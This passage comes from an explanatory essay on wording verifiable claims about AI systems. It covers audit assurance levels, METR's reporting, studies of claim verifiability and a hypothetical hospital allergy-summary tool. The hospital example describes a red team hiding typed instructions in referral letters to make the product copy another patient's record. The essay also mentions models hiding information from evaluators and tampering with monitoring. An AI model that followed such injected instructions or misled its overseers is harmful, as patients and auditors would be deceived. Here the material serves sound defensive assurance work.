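| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with full access to the models | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties |
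| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Entirely new ways to evade the checks, compromised hardware suppliers, unknown flaws in cryptographic tools |

They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. As of January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all such developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

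The statements about what an audit cannot detect are especially useful at AAL-1, because "we found no evidence" would also be true after a careless test. The reader needs to know which abilities the auditors could have missed. The exception for cryptographic tools matters even at AAL-4, given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

People could misread an AAL the way they misread an EAL, because the number describes confidence in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. They want each report to state its scope, exclusions, level, conclusions and reasoning. A company that advertised only "AAL-2 certified" would repeat Microsoft's omission.

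### How METR words its reports

The evaluator METR already includes many of these parts in its reports. A table in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists key assumptions beside the OpenAI assertions that support them. One assumption is that training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information or otherwise make the results misleading. Tests of the finished model can't easily establish this, and the table shows readers where the conclusion depends on OpenAI's assertions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an earlier "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 and reports that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in its results. These answers, like any from a party being examined, are stronger evidence if that party would face consequences for answering falsely.

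The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report also states the assumption METR uses to get from test results to risk, so readers can challenge it. METR treats its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world ability, because AI agents have rarely done as well in real situations as in benchmarks. This is the reverse of the usual warning that a test score is only a lower bound. The assumption may be reasonable for the agents METR has studied, but it could fail for a new model or for a user with better tools.

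METR (2026) is equally open about the limits of its independence in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, on the informal understanding that it was checking for confidential material and not approving conclusions. METR did not change any conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A favourable report is weaker evidence if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

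METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside four companies, states that its assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Readers can see from these dates that it came before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The report also states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, which readers could not tell from the redactions alone.

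### How many public claims outsiders can verify

Most public claims about AI are less exact. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury assessed whether an outsider could verify each claim using only the information released with it, and scored the claims on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21 per cent were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the test.

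This was a small proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share would run from about 13 to 33 per cent. Whether outsiders can verify a claim also does not determine whether it is true.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study, found a similar weakness in safety claims. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (developers' summaries of their models) and 24 evaluation reports. Overall, 38.1 per cent of the claims were well supported, but only 26.3 per cent of the safety claims were. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because Mahule measured how well the documents support a claim, while the other study measured whether outsiders can verify it.

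Software can find some of the gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that flags an evaluation result if any field needed to rerun the test is blank. The system checks only whether the fields are filled in, so a developer could still pass by entering false information.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes scoring public documents from 0 to 4 in eight categories, including scope, threat model, evidence, safeguards and monitoring. The category weights add up to 100, so a document scoring 3 in every category would get 75. Samadi reports confidence in the evidence separately, as high, medium or low, because a clear document may rely on evidence that no outsider has seen. This separation matters because a reader could easily mistake 75 out of 100 for a safety score.

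### The hospital's four claims, rewritten

Suppose the hospital asks its vendor to restate the results in its four documents. The claim about the signature could read:

> The file for version 4.1 of the model, identified by the SHA-256 hash in your contract, has not changed since someone signed it with our release key on 1 October 2026. You can verify this with the public key in the contract. The check is valid only if nobody else has used our private key and the signature scheme is unbroken. It cannot detect faults or backdoors that were in the file when we signed it, and it does not cover the rest of the product. This statement is valid through 30 June 2027, by which time we will have moved to a new signature scheme, unless we withdraw the key or version 4.1 sooner.

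The claim about the evaluation could read:

> In October 2026 our own staff ran version 4.1 of the model, uncompressed and with full access to its settings, on 10,000 sets of complete, typed English notes. We drew these at random from last year's discharges at three general hospitals. A program compared each draft with the patient's coded allergy table and found no omissions. If your summaries resemble these cases and the program caught every omission, we are 95 per cent confident that the model omits a coded allergy from fewer than one summary in 3,300. We did not test attacks, dictated notes, notes that the product had shortened, or allergies recorded only as free text. This result lapses when we change the model or its instructions, and on 31 October 2027 at the latest.

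The claim about the red team could read:

> In November 2026 four outside specialists, whom we paid, spent 300 hours trying to make the complete product, version 4.1, copy out another patient's record. They hid typed instructions in 500 referral letters and adapted them after seeing how the product responded. They did not have the model's weights. None of the letters worked. We cannot infer from this result how often real attacks would succeed, because an attacker may find a letter that works. The specialists did not try scanned images or attacks by hospital staff. The result assumes that outsiders can reach the product only through letters. It lapses when we change the product or anyone reports a successful attack, and on 30 November 2027 at the latest.

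The claim about the audit could read:

> In September 2026 an accounting firm, which we chose and paid, checked whether our staff had run the allergy test before each release in the year to 31 August. It had access to our release logs and assumed they were genuine. It picked 25 of the 60 releases at random and found a completed test for each. With 95 per cent confidence, staff skipped the test for no more than five of the 60. The firm did not judge whether the test was good or compare any summaries with patients' records. The finding does not cover later releases, including version 4.1.

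The exact wording makes clear two problems that were not visible in the original documents. The audit does not cover the version on sale, and the evaluation tested the model, whereas the red team tested the complete product. The table lists what the committee still has to assume and what evidence would help.

| Premise without enough support | Further evidence |
|---|---|
| The vendor signs only files that it has tested well | A signed test report for the same hash, and the vendor's rules for refusing to sign |
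| The complete product does as well on the hospital's notes as the model did in the test | A trial on the hospital's past patients, including dictated, shortened and free-text notes |
| Attackers will do no better than the four specialists | A second red team with more access and scanned images, and proof that the tool can open only one patient's record |
| Staff tested version 4.1 before its release, and the allergy test works | The test record, and a trial of the test on summaries from which someone has deliberately removed allergies |
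| Doctors will notice most remaining omissions | An exercise in which doctors review drafts under normal time pressure, some with an allergy removed |
| The tool is unlikely to harm patients in other ways | A search by ward staff for other hazards, such as wrong doses and invented findings, and tests for each |

The committee needs the proof as well as a second red team, because no red team can rule out a better attack.

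The hospital could begin its trial with 200 past patients. If the product missed an allergy for one patient in 50, the chance of finding no misses would be 0.98^200, or less than 2 per cent, so the trial would probably reveal a large difference in the miss rate between the vendor's test and the wards. To support a limit of one miss in 3,300 for its own notes, the hospital would need about 10,000 cases without a miss, which is feasible if a program can do most of the comparisons.

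### A decision still needs a yes or no

The committee might object that, after reading four long paragraphs, it still has to decide whether to buy the tool. It can make that decision easier by agreeing on its requirements before it sees the results. For example, it could require an omission rate below one in 3,000 on the hospital's own notes and proof that the tool cannot open other patients' records. It could then approve the tool for a particular use, such as drafts that a doctor checks, but not for summaries that go straight to patients.

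Buyers can also rely on a simple "certified" label, but then someone else has chosen the requirements. That works well when buyers have similar needs and the certifier has tested for those needs, as with electrical plugs. Windows 2000 buyers had very different needs, and many planned to connect it to the internet.

### Whether anyone reads the caveats

People do ignore long documents. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Plenty of professionals likewise read about the EAL4 certificate without reading the profile, though a purchasing committee should be more careful than someone shopping for software at home.

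A better format can help readers a great deal. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, showed people advertisements for two heartburn drugs, along with either a short table of each drug's benefits and side effects or the usual printed summary. When asked which drug they would take, 68 per cent of those with the table chose the more effective one, compared with 31 per cent of those with the summary.

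Vendors may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make buyers distrust them. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and less than vague verbal warnings did. This suggests that vendors should put a figure on their uncertainty where they can.

Labels can work even if few buyers read them, because they may change what manufacturers do. A 2019 review by Shangguan and colleagues pooled 60 studies of food labels and found that labelling cut consumers' calorie intake by about 7 per cent and the artificial trans fat in manufacturers' products by about 64 per cent. This may not carry over to AI, because laboratories can measure trans fat in food far more easily than outsiders can check what a developer discloses. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*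 (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data.

The hospital's vendor could open the report with a short version of its evaluation claim: "Version 4.1 omitted no coded allergies in 10,000 tests on complete, typed notes. We have not tested dictated or shortened notes." This is short enough for everyone on the committee to read, and the full claim can follow for those who will check it.

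### Exact wording as a shield

A vendor could use exact wording to protect itself. It might advertise the tool for every ward, limit its formal claims to typed notes, and then blame the hospital when the tool misses an allergy in a dictated note. The claim would be accurate, but the hospital, which knows less about the tool, would bear the risk. The contract can prevent this by naming the intended use and requiring the vendor either to support a claim for that use or to state that it has no evidence for one. It can also make the vendor responsible for any use it advertises.

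Exact statements can also be used against the company that makes them. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that new US state laws will produce records that others can compare with what companies tell customers and investors. If the two differ, the company may face lawsuits or regulatory action. This gives vendors a reason to match their advertising to their evidence, but it may also tempt them to keep the required records vague. Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026) add that advertising can become inaccurate when a supplier changes the model behind a product.

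### What to keep from attackers

Attackers can learn from the vendor's red-team claim that nobody has tried scanned images, but they would probably have thought of using them anyway. The hospital needs to know this so that it can block images until someone tests them. Publishing a letter that works would be riskier, because anyone could copy it.

Claims about dangerous abilities are harder for outsiders to check because the prompts, test materials and model access they need may themselves be sensitive. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that current practice is unnecessarily inconsistent, since reproducibility is optional and developers follow no common standard. As an example of what is possible, it cites an Anthropic evaluation that used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could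 repeat it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Readers of the summary have to trust the auditor, so they need to know who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the company could have stopped the auditor from publishing an unfavourable conclusion.
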